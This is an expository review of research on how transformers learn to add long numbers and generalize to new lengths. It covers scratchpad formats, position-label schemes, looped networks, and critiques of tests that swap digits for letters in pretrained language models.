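Xiao and Liu (2025) point out in *Generalizing Reasoning Problems to Longer Lengths* that the proofs that a model can learn reasoning from written steps apply only to problems of the lengths in the training data, so they give no reason to expect success on longer ones. Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Extrapolation by Association* that training on longer problems in a different task can make up for this, at least when the tasks are related. In *Length Generalization via Auxiliary Tasks*, Awasthi et al. (2025)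 show that, within their theoretical framework, doing well on the right set of additional tasks guarantees success on longer problems. Their additional tasks are closely tied to the structure of the main one, and they tested the idea on problems such as sorting and reversing sequences. This kind of transfer does not require a general ability to follow instructions.

RF-pretraining probably included tasks similar to addition. At least, many of the tasks use the same loop, which takes an item from a list, updates a running value and repeats until the list is empty. LeetCode also has exercises that are essentially addition, such as adding two binary numbers. If any of these were among the training tasks, the 32B model was trained to carry digits at lengths up to 15 before it was trained on decimal addition.

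Repeating RF-pretraining with the same tasks but no problems longer than 5 would separate the two explanations. If Meta-RFFT kept its lead, the variety of rules would have to be responsible. One could also train the single-task model on some long traces from one unrelated task. If that closed most of the gap, the model had mainly lacked experience with long traces. The ablations in the first version vary the wording of the rules and the amount of training, but not the problem lengths.

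On the present evidence, it seems safest to conclude that Meta-RFFT taught the models only to keep a familiar kind of loop going for longer and to read new rules made from simple operations on lists and numbers. Experience with length alone does not easily explain the results on the artificial programs and the English instructions.

Hu, Kang and colleagues suggest that such models might decide legal cases according to statute, but neither skill is yet the one they hope for. Statutes have few loops and many exceptions, and applying a statutory term to a case is the kind of difficult single step that the researchers excluded.

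### Copying the last line with small changes

A group at Harvard reached much longer sums without stating any rule. Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, used a scratchpad in which every line is a copy of the line before it, with a few small changes. The idea comes from the Turing machine. This is how their format adds 4,324 and 139:

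| What the model writes | What it means |
|---|---|
| `4324+139` | The problem |
| `432e+13j(1,3)` | 4 + 9 = 13, so write 3 and carry 1 |
| `43c+1d(0,63)` | 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, no carry |
| `4d+b(0,463)` | 3 + 1 + 0 = 4, no carry |
| `e+^(0,4463)` | 4 and nothing to add, no carry |
| `4463` | The answer |

The letters a to j stand for the digits 0 to 9, so e is 4 and j is 9, and they mark the digits the model is currently adding. The brackets contain the carry and the result so far. On the next line, the marked digits disappear and the letters move one place to the left.

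Hou and colleagues trained a 150-million-parameter transformer from scratch to add numbers of up to 50 digits. It got 98% of 100-digit sums right, which corresponds to an error in about 0.02% of columns, roughly an eighth of the rate implied by Meta-RFFT's result at 30 digits. Using similar formats, their models trained on numbers of up to 50 digits also multiplied 100-digit numbers by one-digit and three-digit numbers, with 97% accuracy in each case.

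Hou and colleagues got strong results on long sums only when they combined the scratchpad with Hard-ALiBi, a method of representing the order of tokens that earlier work had found to be good for copying long texts. In their best version, six of the 16 attention heads in each layer attend only to the nearest few tokens, while the other ten attend to the whole text but receive no information about position. They also limited the model to the latest 500 tokens as it wrote. A line for a 100-digit sum has about 200 characters, so this is enough for the previous line and the one in progress, and the model never has to process a text longer than those it trained on.

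This supports the suspicion that written procedures are limited at new lengths more by copying than by knowledge of the rule. The Harvard model recites nothing, but its design makes copying reliable, though not perfectly so. Results on the longest sums varied considerably across five runs that differed only in their random starting weights.

Hou and colleagues also trained transformers to imitate randomly generated Turing machines, and the transformers generalized from inputs of 50 tokens to inputs of more than 100. Since a Turing machine can carry out any algorithm, they suggest that the method could work for any algorithmic task. They prove that a transformer can in principle simulate any such machine, but not that training will find that solution. Their addition results come from a network built for the purpose, which, unlike a model trained with Meta-RFFT, doesn't have to preserve language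 ability or read new instructions.

### The price of writing everything down

Procedures that copy their data at every step soon become long. If each step of a sum rewrites the remaining digits, a 30-digit sum needs about 36 times as much copying as a five-digit one. In *Number Cookbook*, which shares several authors with the RFFT papers, Yang and colleagues worked out the longest numbers whose rule-following traces fit into 2,000 tokens:

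| Task | Whole numbers | Decimals | Fractions | Scientific notation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | 20 digits | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Multiplying | 12 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Finding the larger number | 100 | 50 | 20 | 100 |

(Their test has no problems longer than 20 digits for hard tasks or 100 for easy ones, so some of these figures may understate what would fit.)

Current models can handle texts many times longer than 2,000 tokens, so the limit matters less now than the time spent and the added chances of error. The benefit of rule-following varies considerably between tasks. When the task was to pick the larger of two numbers in scientific notation, with 38 to 40 digits, rule-following gave 100% accuracy, but the model fine-tuned on direct answers already reached 97% to 98%. Rule-following helped much more with finding remainders, though accuracy had already fallen to 67% at six digits.

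Preparing the data also takes work. Hu, Kang and colleagues had a language model draft the rules, but they wrote a script by hand for each task to produce the traces. Anyone with such a script can already compute the answers, so for arithmetic the method is more useful as an experiment than as a tool. One-shot prompting reduces this work, because a new task then needs only a rule and one worked example.

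Another way to keep long work manageable is to summarise it along the way. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) describes a method in which models do this instead of generating one unbroken text, and reports that they can extend their reasoning to about ten times the lengths they trained on. The method is meant to solve harder problems with more computation, not to execute a given procedure. Column addition would be a demanding test of it, because a summary that lost a single carry would make the answer wrong.

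## Small transformers that learn to add longer numbers without reciting rules

Small transformers can learn to add numbers several times longer than any they trained on while writing only the answer, so a model doesn't have to recite a rule to add longer numbers. Researchers achieved this in 2023 and 2024 by training networks from random weights on plain sums and changing how the numbers are written or how the network represents positions. But these changes built part of the procedure into the format or the network by indicating which digits belong in the same column.

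### Finding the digits of a column

*Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2024) divides addition into finding the right two digits and adding them with the carry. Adding two digits and a carry involves a fixed number of cases at any length, but finding the digits gets harder as the numbers grow. Networks trained on sums of up to ten digits and tested on 11 often used a digit next to the correct one.

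Transformers usually get information about order from a position encoding. The simplest kind numbers the tokens from left to right and learns a list of values for each position. This suits ordinary text better than column addition, because the positions of the digits in a column depend on how long the numbers are. In 653 + 049, the units digits are the third and seventh tokens, but in a sum of two ten-digit numbers they are the tenth and 21st. A network that has learned which positions to attend to in short sums therefore has to attend to different ones in long sums.

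Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, gave all the digits of a column the same position label. They also padded the shorter number with zeros and wrote the answer backwards, so 653 + 49 = 702 became 653+049=2070:

| Token | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
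| Coupled label | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

To write each digit of the answer, the network can attend to the input digits whose label is one lower than that of the latest token. The equals sign is labelled 9, so the network starts with the digits labelled 8, which are 3 and 9. They add up to 12, so it writes 2. The digits labelled 7 are 5 and 4, which make 10 with the carry from 3 + 9, so it then writes 0.

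The hundreds column shows why writing the answer backwards helps. The tens column, 5 + 4, produces a carry only if it received one. The 0 just written there shows that it did, since the digit would otherwise have been 9, so the network doesn't have to go back to the units. It adds 6 + 0 + 1 and writes 7, followed by a final 0. At every step it needs only two neighbouring columns, however long the numbers are. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, which used the same idea in 2023, compares the latest digit of the answer to a built-in scratchpad.

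During training, the labels start from a random number (6 in the example), so even short sums train the network on high labels. The highest label used in training limits how long a sum the network can handle.

Cho and colleagues prove that a transformer with one layer and two attention heads can use these labels to add very long numbers. The networks they trained had attention patterns much like those in the proof. This similarity is more direct evidence of column-by-column addition than researchers have found in the pretrained models.

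McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, developed a similar scheme, Abacus embeddings, at about the same time. It labels each digit by its position from the start of the number. They also wrote the input numbers backwards, so the units digit always has the first label. An older method, *index hints*, puts the labels into the text as letters. For example, 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2+a3b9=a8b1. This requires no change to the network, but it doubles the length of the text, and the network must output the letters too.

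### Sums of 100 and 200 digits

The best-known results come from networks trained from random weights:

| Method | Digits in training | Digits in test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index hints, ordinary positions (2023) | Up to just over 40 | 50 | Perfect in most runs |
| Index hints, FIRE positions (2024) | Up to 40 | 100 | Over 98% in the best of ten runs |
| Abacus embeddings (2024) | Up to 20 | 100 | Up to 99% |
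| Position coupling (2024) | Up to 30 | 200 | Over 95% in the median run |

(FIRE is a position encoding that adjusts attention by a learned function of the distance between tokens.)

If errors were equally likely in every column, 95% accuracy on 200-digit sums would mean an error in about 0.03% of columns. Meta-RFFT's result on 30-digit sums implies a rate more than six times as high, so adding long numbers accurately doesn't depend on written steps. With position coupling, training on longer numbers also increased the length that networks could add, from 70 digits when they were trained on up to ten to 500 when they were trained on up to 160.

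Random sums are a fairly weak test even at new lengths, because long chains of carries are rare in them. A carry into a column causes a carry out of it only when the column's digits add up to 9, which happens in one column out of ten. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* also reports tests on sums such as 381 + 619 = 1000, in which a carry runs through every column. With index hints, networks could add longer random numbers whether they wrote the answer forwards or backwards, but only those that wrote it backwards succeeded on longer sums with the longest possible chains.

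The forward networks had probably learned to look only a few columns to the right, which nearly always works on random sums. When the researchers trained forward networks on sums with carry chains of every length in equal proportion, the networks did generalize to long chains. The more varied training set removed the shortcut without giving the networks written steps or a rule.

Researchers disagree about which techniques matter. Zhou and colleagues found index hints crucial, but the hints did not work for the networks in *Number Cookbook*. In those experiments, padding with zeros helped about as much as writing numbers backwards, which suggests that both mainly help the network line up the digits.

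Like the length tests of rule-following fine-tuning (RFFT), these tests include the column facts in the training data, so they don't show whether a network could work out a column fact missing from that data.

### What a network learns without the labels

In *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) explain why transformers with a separate encoding for each position fail on numbers longer than those in training. In sums of four-digit numbers, the fifth digit of the answer from the right is always 0 or 1, because only a carry can reach it. A network trained on these sums therefore sees no examples of any other digit there. Xu and colleagues predict that it will ignore the extra digits of longer numbers, computing 91,234 + 15,678 as 1,234 + 5,678 and answering 6,912.

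If the network instead relies on the distances between digits, it can apply what it learned in one column to the next. Their analysis predicts that it will fail only where a carry depends on more columns than appeared together in training. After training on n-digit numbers, failure requires n − 1 consecutive columns that each add up to 9, and the chance of such a run just before any given column is 1 in 10ⁿ⁻¹. Both predictions assume unlimited training, but the experiments match them.

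In their analysis, networks that learn to give a sum's remainder after division by 100 can handle longer numbers with any position encoding, because only the last two digits of each number affect the answer. They fail when the divisor is 101, since the earlier digits then matter too. Success on longer inputs is therefore good evidence of a general procedure only when the extra digits affect the answer.

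Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, traced step by step how very small networks fail to add longer numbers. The training data were all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, written in the form 49+07=056. The network got 92% of these sums right, but only 0.08% when Shintani wrote the same sums with an extra zero in front of each number, as in 049+007=0056. Missing column facts cannot explain this drop, because the training data contained all 200 of them.

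Adding the three-digit layout to the training data raised the second figure to 44%, but accuracy on the original layout dropped to 59%. The network still could not add real three-digit numbers. The hundreds digit of the answer had only ever been 0 or 1, so the network used it as a signal that a carry had arrived, much as Xu and colleagues' analysis would predict.

Shintani then added training examples aimed at this mistake. These examples changed how the network treated the hundreds digit, but accuracy on three-digit sums was still under 5%. The network now often got the first two digits of the answer right and the last two wrong. Further examples that trained it to join the two halves brought accuracy to between 54% and 70%, depending on the carries. With the same amount of other data, accuracy was between 31% and 42%. In a larger network, most of the remaining errors were in the tens digit,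 and another set of targeted examples raised accuracy on the hardest sums from 66% to 82%.

A single score would have hidden these results. The experiment also weakens the idea that knowing every column fact is enough, because the network had seen each fact in the units or tens but never in the hundreds. Changing the position encoding to simplified versions of position coupling and Abacus embeddings still left accuracy on the three-digit layout at practically zero. The most likely reason is that all the training sums had the same length. Cho and colleagues and McLeish and colleagues trained on many lengths. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, networks that learned to count did not generalize to longer sequences when all the training sequences had the same length.

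### Borrowing length from a related task

Long examples of related tasks can also help a transformer add longer numbers. Cai and colleagues trained six-layer transformers with an ordinary position encoding on backwards addition of up to 16 digits. Networks trained only on this task failed on longer numbers. Cai and colleagues then added two tasks with numbers of up to 32 digits: adding each column while ignoring the carries, and marking where the carries occur. With this training, the networks could add numbers of up to about 32 digits, even though the complete sums in their training still had at most 16. Training on subtraction of up to 32 digits had the same effect.

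In a control experiment, the longer task was formatted like addition but only required the network to copy the first number, and it did not help with longer sums. So practice with long inputs is not enough, and the other task has to involve a similar procedure. If the same is true of Meta-RFFT, practice with length alone would not explain its success, but practice with closely related loops might.

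The borrowing worked best when the longer task was no more than twice the length of the main one, and results varied considerably between five runs that differed only in their random starting weights. Where it worked, the two tasks tended to use the same attention heads, which suggests that the network applied the same parts to both.

Pre-training on ordinary text seems to provide some of the same benefit. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned copies of SmolLM-360M, a small language model, saved at different points in its pre-training. The model could not do backwards addition before fine-tuning. Copies saved later in pre-training generalized better to numbers longer than those in fine-tuning.

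### Repeating layers instead of writing steps

A network can also do more computation internally on longer problems by running the same layers repeatedly. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) describes networks that repeat their layers more times for harder problems and are trained only on final answers. When McLeish and colleagues combined looping with Abacus embeddings, average accuracy on numbers longer than those in training, up to 100 digits, rose from 92.9% to 99.1%.

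Looping is much less reliable without column labels. Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, trained networks on binary sums such as 1011 + 0110 = 10001, with fewer than 20 digits, and tested them on 20 to 60. The networks used no position encoding and wrote the answer in the normal order. A three-layer block ran a variable number of times. Kuo and colleagues compared four ways of setting that number and trained 32 networks with each:

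| Loops in training | Accuracy at the best loop count | Accuracy at the loop count the method selects | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 34.2% | 17.8% | 7.4 points |
| One per digit | 22.1% | 14.3% | 9.9 points |
| One per digit, plus or minus up to 5 at random | 30.9% | 29.6% | 5.9 points |
| Number learned by the network | 45.0% | 39.2% | 2.7 points |

In the first column of results, the best loop count for each sum is chosen using the correct answer, so the column measures whether the network reaches the answer at any loop count. The standard deviations refer to this measure. Ordinary transformers with three or 60 layers learned the short sums but became much less accurate soon after 20 digits. Some looped networks stayed accurate well beyond that, while the accuracy of others collapsed, even though all had learned the training lengths.

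Kuo and colleagues attribute part of the problem to tying loop count to input length during training. A network that always runs 12 times on 12-digit sums may learn something that works only at that count. Varying the count made the results more consistent, but consistent results were not always accurate. On a copying task, the learned loop count gave the most consistent runs but the lowest accuracy at the best loop count.

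A network can extend to longer problems without errors when its designers build in more of the procedure. In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) built a looped transformer with 280 parameters that evaluates logical expressions. Each pass evaluates the innermost brackets. In ((1 OR 0) AND (NOT 0)), the first pass turns both inner brackets into 1, and the second evaluates 1 AND 1.

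Ito and colleagues first set the parameters by hand and proved that the network gives the right answer at any depth of nesting. They then trained it from random weights on expressions with one or two levels of brackets, and the parameters it learned also gave exact answers on deeper expressions. Variants reached 100% on modular arithmetic and on ListOps, a benchmark of nested list operations.

This is reasoning by rules under Hu and colleagues' definition, because the loop applies a few unit rules, the entries in the tables for AND, OR and NOT, at any depth. But the loop is part of the design, the position encoding counts brackets to find the innermost ones, and the input must be fully bracketed. Training had to supply only the tables and the settings of a mechanism that already had the right form. As with Wei's grid for multiplication, the result shows what a network can learn once someone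 has solved the layout problem.

### Why some runs learn the general method and others don't

A transformer needs very few parameters to add numbers of a fixed length. In 2026 the computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos set a challenge to build the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. AI coding agents produced the first trained entries, which had 6,080 and 1,644 parameters. *Infinity Machine* (2026) reports an AI-designed transformer with five parameters that got all 10,010 test sums right. Its position encoding repeats every 11 tokens, which is the distance between matching digits in two ten-digit numbers with one separator between them. The design is therefore specific to that length, and the challenge does not test longer numbers.

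Large networks thus have more than enough capacity for column addition, but they don't always learn it. Zhou and colleagues trained ten networks that differed only in their starting weights. All ten fitted the training data almost perfectly and made no errors on new sums of up to 40 digits, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely. Changing the order of the training data had a similar effect. Cho and colleagues found that networks with six layers did slightly worse on long sums than those with one to five, although a deeper network can represent everything a shallower one can. They suspect that the extra capacity makes shortcuts easier to learn.

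Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, found two such solutions inside trained networks. They trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers, which all the networks learned to do perfectly. When the researchers removed the second layer's attention, some networks still sorted every list and others failed almost completely, so some had learned to sort in one stage and others in two. Only the two-stage networks could also sort longer lists, which they did almost perfectly.

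The difference comes from inputs that are rare in training. The single-stage networks could not sort runs of consecutive numbers, such as a shuffled list of 41 to 56, even at the length they had trained on. Random lists of 16 numbers rarely look like that, so the weakness did not affect their scores at that length. In longer lists drawn from the same range, numbers close in value become common. In the two-stage networks, the first layer mostly handled these close numbers and the second handled larger gaps. The first layer also seemed to help the second by narrowing its search for the next number.

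Both kinds of network had trained on the same examples in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. By choosing how large these weights were in each layer, the researchers could steer a network towards either solution. A general solution was available, but training sometimes produced the other one because nothing in the usual data penalised it. The holes in Hu and colleagues' grids may have arisen in the same way. More elaborate solutions do not always generalise better, though. In finding the smallest number in a list, the single-stage networks did better on longer lists.

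Theory provides only partial guidance. The conjecture in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* requires a short program that suits a transformer and works at every length, and training data varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on those data. Plain addition fails the first condition because finding the middle of the input and the matching digits requires arithmetic on positions. With index hints, the network only has to match letters. Abbe and colleagues doubt that the existence of a short program is enough, because a large network with random starting weights mixes many computations together and may not find that program.

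There is also no general way to calculate how long the training examples need to be. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) considers an ideal learner that sees every example up to some length and knows how complex the correct program can be. It proves that even then, for transformers with two or more layers, no algorithm can calculate a training length that guarantees success on all longer inputs. If the numbers inside the transformer have a fixed precision, as they do on real computers, such a length can be calculated, but in the worst case it grows exponentially with the size of the program. Success at the tested lengths therefore can't, in general, be turned into a guarantee for longer ones. These results cover every task that such transformers can represent, so they don't mean that addition in particular is hard to learn.

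### Changing a model that already exists

Nearly all these networks were trained from random weights on only one or a few tasks. Someone had to label in advance which tokens belong together, and labels made for addition may not suit another task. In the text that language models process, numbers appear in dates, prices and telephone numbers, usually written forwards and often split into tokens of several digits.

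*Number Cookbook* applies the methods to Llama 3.1 8B, changing the pretrained model's position encoding, tokenizer or number format and fine-tuning it. Performance dropped substantially, and none of the settings the researchers tried matched fine-tuning without the changes, which greatly improved performance on many number tasks after only 800 training steps. They think the changes conflict with what the model has already learned. They had good reasons to expect an improvement, because in networks they trained from scratch, one token per digit worked better than two or three, and the position encoding that Llama uses encouraged a shortcut tied to the lengths in training.

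*NumeroLogic* (2024) reports that one change of format, writing the number of digits in front of each number, improved arithmetic in pretrained models of up to seven billion parameters. This adds information to the text without changing the number itself or the network's design. RFFT has the same advantage, because a pretrained model can learn to write RFFT traces with its existing tokenizer and position encoding.

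## Adding with unfamiliar symbols, and how newer models fare

A model that adds by a general procedure should be able to add with any ten symbols in place of the digits, if it can learn how they combine. When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on base-9 sums written in letters, accuracy again dropped in the square of sums withheld from training. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested models as released, with symbols substituted for digits. They also checked whether models still got a sum right when the two numbers were swapped, and how accuracy changed with length. They conclude that the models match patterns and have not learned the rules of addition.

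Yan and colleagues' dataset has 100,000 sums of numbers up to 2⁶⁴, which has 20 digits. It includes every pair of numbers below 100 and random pairs of equal length from three to 20 digits, and each sum also appears with its numbers swapped. They say they tested 12 leading models, though their appendix has results for more than 30. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are for an earlier generation.

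### Letters in place of digits

In one of the ten codes, the letters u, d, a, i, h, v, e, y, r and c stand for 0 to 9, so 1996 + 126 becomes dcce + dae. The prompt gives an addition table for the letters, with entries such as d + d = a and v + v = du, then describes column addition and gives two worked examples, all without mentioning digits.

| Model | Digits | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.81% | 7.51% |
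| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.92% | 16.14% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 94.88% | 14.21% |
| GPT-4o | 93.39% | 9.59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.00% | 0.58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 99.16% | 55.99% |

According to the abstract, accuracy on symbols is 7.5% or less. That is true of Claude, but several other models scored higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the newest model in the table, got more than half of the sums right.

A model that adds by rule should pass this test, because the prompt contains everything the procedure needs. But the prompts behind the two columns of scores differ in more than their symbols. The digit prompt only asks the model to think step by step, while the letter prompt prescribes a written method. Testing the models on ordinary digits with that same method would have shown how much of the drop comes from the method.

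Yan and colleagues put no spaces between the letters, so tokenization may also have made the letter sums harder to read, as it may have in Hu and colleagues' experiment.

The low averages also depend on the many long sums. If lengths from three to 20 digits were equally common, a model that got each column right 72% of the time would score only about 7%. That is still poor for a model with the addition table in front of it, but it is not a complete failure to add. Qwen2.5-7B got 29% of letter sums right at one to three digits and almost none beyond that. (Another table in the same appendix gives what seems to be the same model 55% on short letter sums and 24% at four to six digits, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

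In one variant, Yan and colleagues recoded the digits as other digits, so that 0 and 1, for example, might trade places. Qwen2.5-7B got only 1.3% of the short sums right and none of the longer ones. This failure is harder to blame on tokenization, because Qwen models read each digit as a separate token. The model did far better with meaningless letters, so the digits' usual meanings probably interfered. This is good evidence that the model's arithmetic is tied to particular symbols.

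De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Deception*, found a related weakness when words replaced digits and operators. They separated the symbols with spaces and told the models what each one stood for. In one code, "what is the capital of France , answer in one word" means 34825 + 6071 =. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 always recognised that they had a sum to do. The two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, sometimes answered the question about France instead or mixed up the two tasks. With random letters or unrelated words, all four almost always attempted the sum. The failure was therefore in choosing between two readings of the prompt rather than in knowing how to add.

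### Swapping the two numbers

A + B equals B + A, so a model that followed the rules of addition perfectly would get both right. Yan and colleagues counted how many of 50,000 such pairs a model solved in one order but not the other. On average, three models with seven or eight billion parameters solved only one order in about a fifth of the pairs.

A rule-user that makes slips would do it too. If a model gets each sum right with probability p, and its errors on the two orders are independent, the chance that it gets A + B right and B + A wrong is p(1 − p). The accuracies that Yan and colleagues report for these models give the following predictions:

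| Model | Accuracy on digits | Pairs predicted from independent slips | Pairs observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0% | 7,055 | 7,442 |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.0% | 11,046 | 11,918 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.3% | 12,278 | 13,324 |

The observed counts are only 5% to 9% higher than predicted. If Yan and colleagues counted failures in either order, as one sentence of the paper suggests, the predictions double and the models were more consistent than they would be if their errors were independent. The counts therefore mostly reflect how often the models are wrong, and are little evidence of whether order affects their answers.

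Yan and colleagues ran each sum ten times and made a separate count of the pairs that showed the failure every time. This proves little when the software always picks the most probable token, because the ten runs then largely repeat one another. It is a better test when the software picks tokens partly at random, because an occasional slip should not recur in all ten runs. Under that condition, the three small models averaged 52 persistent failures in 50,000 pairs, or 0.1%.

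Llama 3.3 70B had 1,771, or 3.5%, which suggests that it handles some sums differently depending on their order. But a procedure with a fixed defect, such as misreading a certain group of digits when it comes first, could produce the same result. Passing would not be strong evidence for a rule either, because a lookup table can store both orders.

### Accuracy that falls and then recovers

Yan and colleagues argue that if a model adds by rule, its accuracy should stay level or fall as numbers get longer. In many models, accuracy instead fell at four to six digits, recovered at eight to ten, and then fell again. Yan and colleagues take this as a sign that the models use different tricks for different lengths.

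Qwen2.5-7B, the only model with printed figures, hardly shows the pattern. Its accuracy falls from 95% at four digits to 84% at eight, stays near 79% from nine to 13, and drops to 68% at 16. By the compounding formula, these accuracies imply an error rate per digit of between 1.8% and 2.6% at every length from five to 16. A solver that ran one procedure with a steady error rate would produce much the same curve, but so could other solvers.

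Where accuracy really does recover, one explanation besides memorised patterns is tokenization. Bie and colleagues asked models to add numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer, and GPT-5 did significantly better when the length was a multiple of three. At other lengths, its three-digit tokens leave a shorter group at the end. An 18-digit sum can therefore be easier than a 17-digit one, even for a model that uses the same method on both. But tokenization alone would not produce a dip at four to six digits and a recovery at eight to ten.

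*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) suggests that Google's Gemini Pro used different algorithms to add numbers of different lengths. The model's accuracy on ordinary addition varied erratically with length, but it followed a smooth curve when the prompt made the model split the numbers into lists of digits and follow one set procedure.

People also switch methods, adding short numbers in their heads and long ones on paper. Someone careless with mental arithmetic would do worst on the longest sums they still did in their heads. Yan and colleagues' digit prompt let models decide how much to write, so a recovery at eight digits may be where some of them began to work more carefully. An uneven accuracy curve is therefore evidence against a single method applied in the same way at every length, but some of the methods could still be general rules.

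### Rules and explanations in the prompt

Yan and colleagues next tried to help the models by describing column addition in the prompt, with worked examples. They report that this lowered Qwen2.5-7B's performance by 29.49 points. Hu and colleagues had seen a similar effect with GPT-3.5 on ordinary addition.

The 29 points, however, match the drop in a score for carrying, not in the share of correct answers. The carrying score fell from 74.5% without rules to an average of 45.0% over three prompts with rules. Another language model, Microsoft's Phi-4, gave the scores by reading each solution and judging whether the carrying was right.

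Phi-4's verdicts look unreliable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99.81% of the digit sums right, but Phi-4 approved its carrying in only 90% of solutions and its column sums in 82%. A solution with wrong column sums is very unlikely to end in the right total, so Phi-4 must have marked down many good solutions, perhaps because they did not show every step. Phi-4 graded the solutions from both kinds of prompt, so the rules probably did some harm, but it is unclear how much.

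Qwen2.5-7B's carrying score also depended on the prompt, at 38%, 55% or 42% for the three it received. Yan and colleagues print one of these prompts, and its examples end with a step that column addition does not need. After finding the digits of 2122, the solution writes out 2 × 1000 + 1 × 100 + 2 × 10 + 2 × 1 and adds up the products. A model that copies this layout for a 20-digit sum has to write 20 products with up to 19 zeros each, which gives it many more chances to make a mistake.

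In another prompt, the model had to explain how addition works before doing the sum. The effect varied widely between models, although Yan and colleagues say the prompt merely kept performance at its earlier level. The carrying score rose from 17% to 27% for Llama 3.2 11B, but fell from 74% to 72% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 47% to 8% for the older Qwen1.5-7B.

Asking Qwen2.5-7B to write the running result after each column of a letter sum lowered its accuracy on short sums from 55% to 29%. Yan and colleagues conclude that its difficulty is in applying the rule, not in keeping track of intermediate results. But the instruction also makes the model copy more letters, and copying was a common source of error in Hu and colleagues' rule-following fine-tuning.

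### Training on one notation and testing on the other

Fine-tuning tests transfer more directly, because the experimenter knows which notation the model practised. Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on sums written in either digits or letters, then tested it on both. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce correct solutions. In preference training, it learned from pairs of its own earlier responses to favour the correct one over the incorrect one.

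| Training | Digits | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.00% | 0.58% |
| Supervised, on digits | 97.17% | 0.00% |
| Preference, on digits | 95.32% | 0.37% |
| Both, on digits | 96.95% | 0.28% |
| Supervised, on letters | 0.00% | 30.66% |
| Preference, on letters | 50.73% | 24.10% |
| Both, on letters | 12.32% | 2.85% |

The table shows no case where training in one notation helped with the other. Supervised training on digits made the model much better at adding with digits, but it lost the little ability it had to add with letters.

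The scores of zero probably overstate how much of its ability to add the model lost. A model that had forgotten how to add would still get an occasional one-digit sum right, so a score of exactly zero suggests that it was answering in the wrong notation or format. Counting the answers that were correct but in the other notation would settle whether it was.

The 30.66% covers sums of all lengths, and accuracy fell steeply as they got longer. The model trained on letters got 97% of sums with one to three digits right, 69% with four to six, 23% with seven to nine, 1% with ten to 12, and none of the longer ones. It had clearly learned to read the letters and combine them in short sums. But its implied error rate per column, calculated from the middle of each range, rises from under 2% for the shortest sums to about 33% at ten to 12 digits, so it had not learned to repeat the procedure reliably.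 The model trained on digits still got 87% right at 18 to 20 digits.

### Does reinforcement learning transfer better?

From these and some other results, Yan and colleagues conclude that methods based on reinforcement learning transfer better to symbols than supervised training does. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, and training makes rewarded behavior more likely. They count preference training as a form of reinforcement learning, though in the version they used, the model learns from a fixed set of responses instead of attempting new problems.

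Their own experiments give the claim little support. After preference training on digits, accuracy on letters was 0.37%, higher than the 0% after supervised training but lower than the 0.58% before any training. Neither method improved accuracy on letters, so there was no transfer to compare, and preference training only reduced accuracy less. After preference training on letters, the model could still do half of the digit sums, again a smaller loss than after supervised training. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, was 20 times higher in the supervised runs. Larger changes to the weights may well have erased more of what the model knew, regardless of the training method.

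The better scores on letters come from smaller models that DeepSeek made from its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek's version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 11.0%, against 0.6% for the ordinary model, and its version of Llama 3.3 70B scored 27.2%, against 4.0%. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen scored 6.9%, against 0.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. Yan and colleagues label the higher-scoring Qwen model a product of reinforcement learning.

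The label is wrong because, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek produced these smaller models by supervised fine-tuning on 800,000 samples generated with R1, without reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning influenced them only indirectly, because R1 was trained with it and the smaller models learned to imitate R1's text.

So the largest gains on letters followed supervised training on long written reasoning, not on sums. Such training suits the task because a model used to writing at length can look up each pair of letters in the table and check its work. Supervised training also did better in DeepSeek's own comparison on harder mathematics. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen trained on R1's samples scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, while one trained by reinforcement learning scored 47.0%.

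Yan and colleagues tested one pair of models that bears on real reinforcement learning. The supervised version of Eurus-2, a seven-billion-parameter model for mathematics, got 0.42% of letter sums right. The version with reinforcement learning got 1.03% right, so about 99% of its answers were still wrong.

### Answering at once, reasoning in writing and running code

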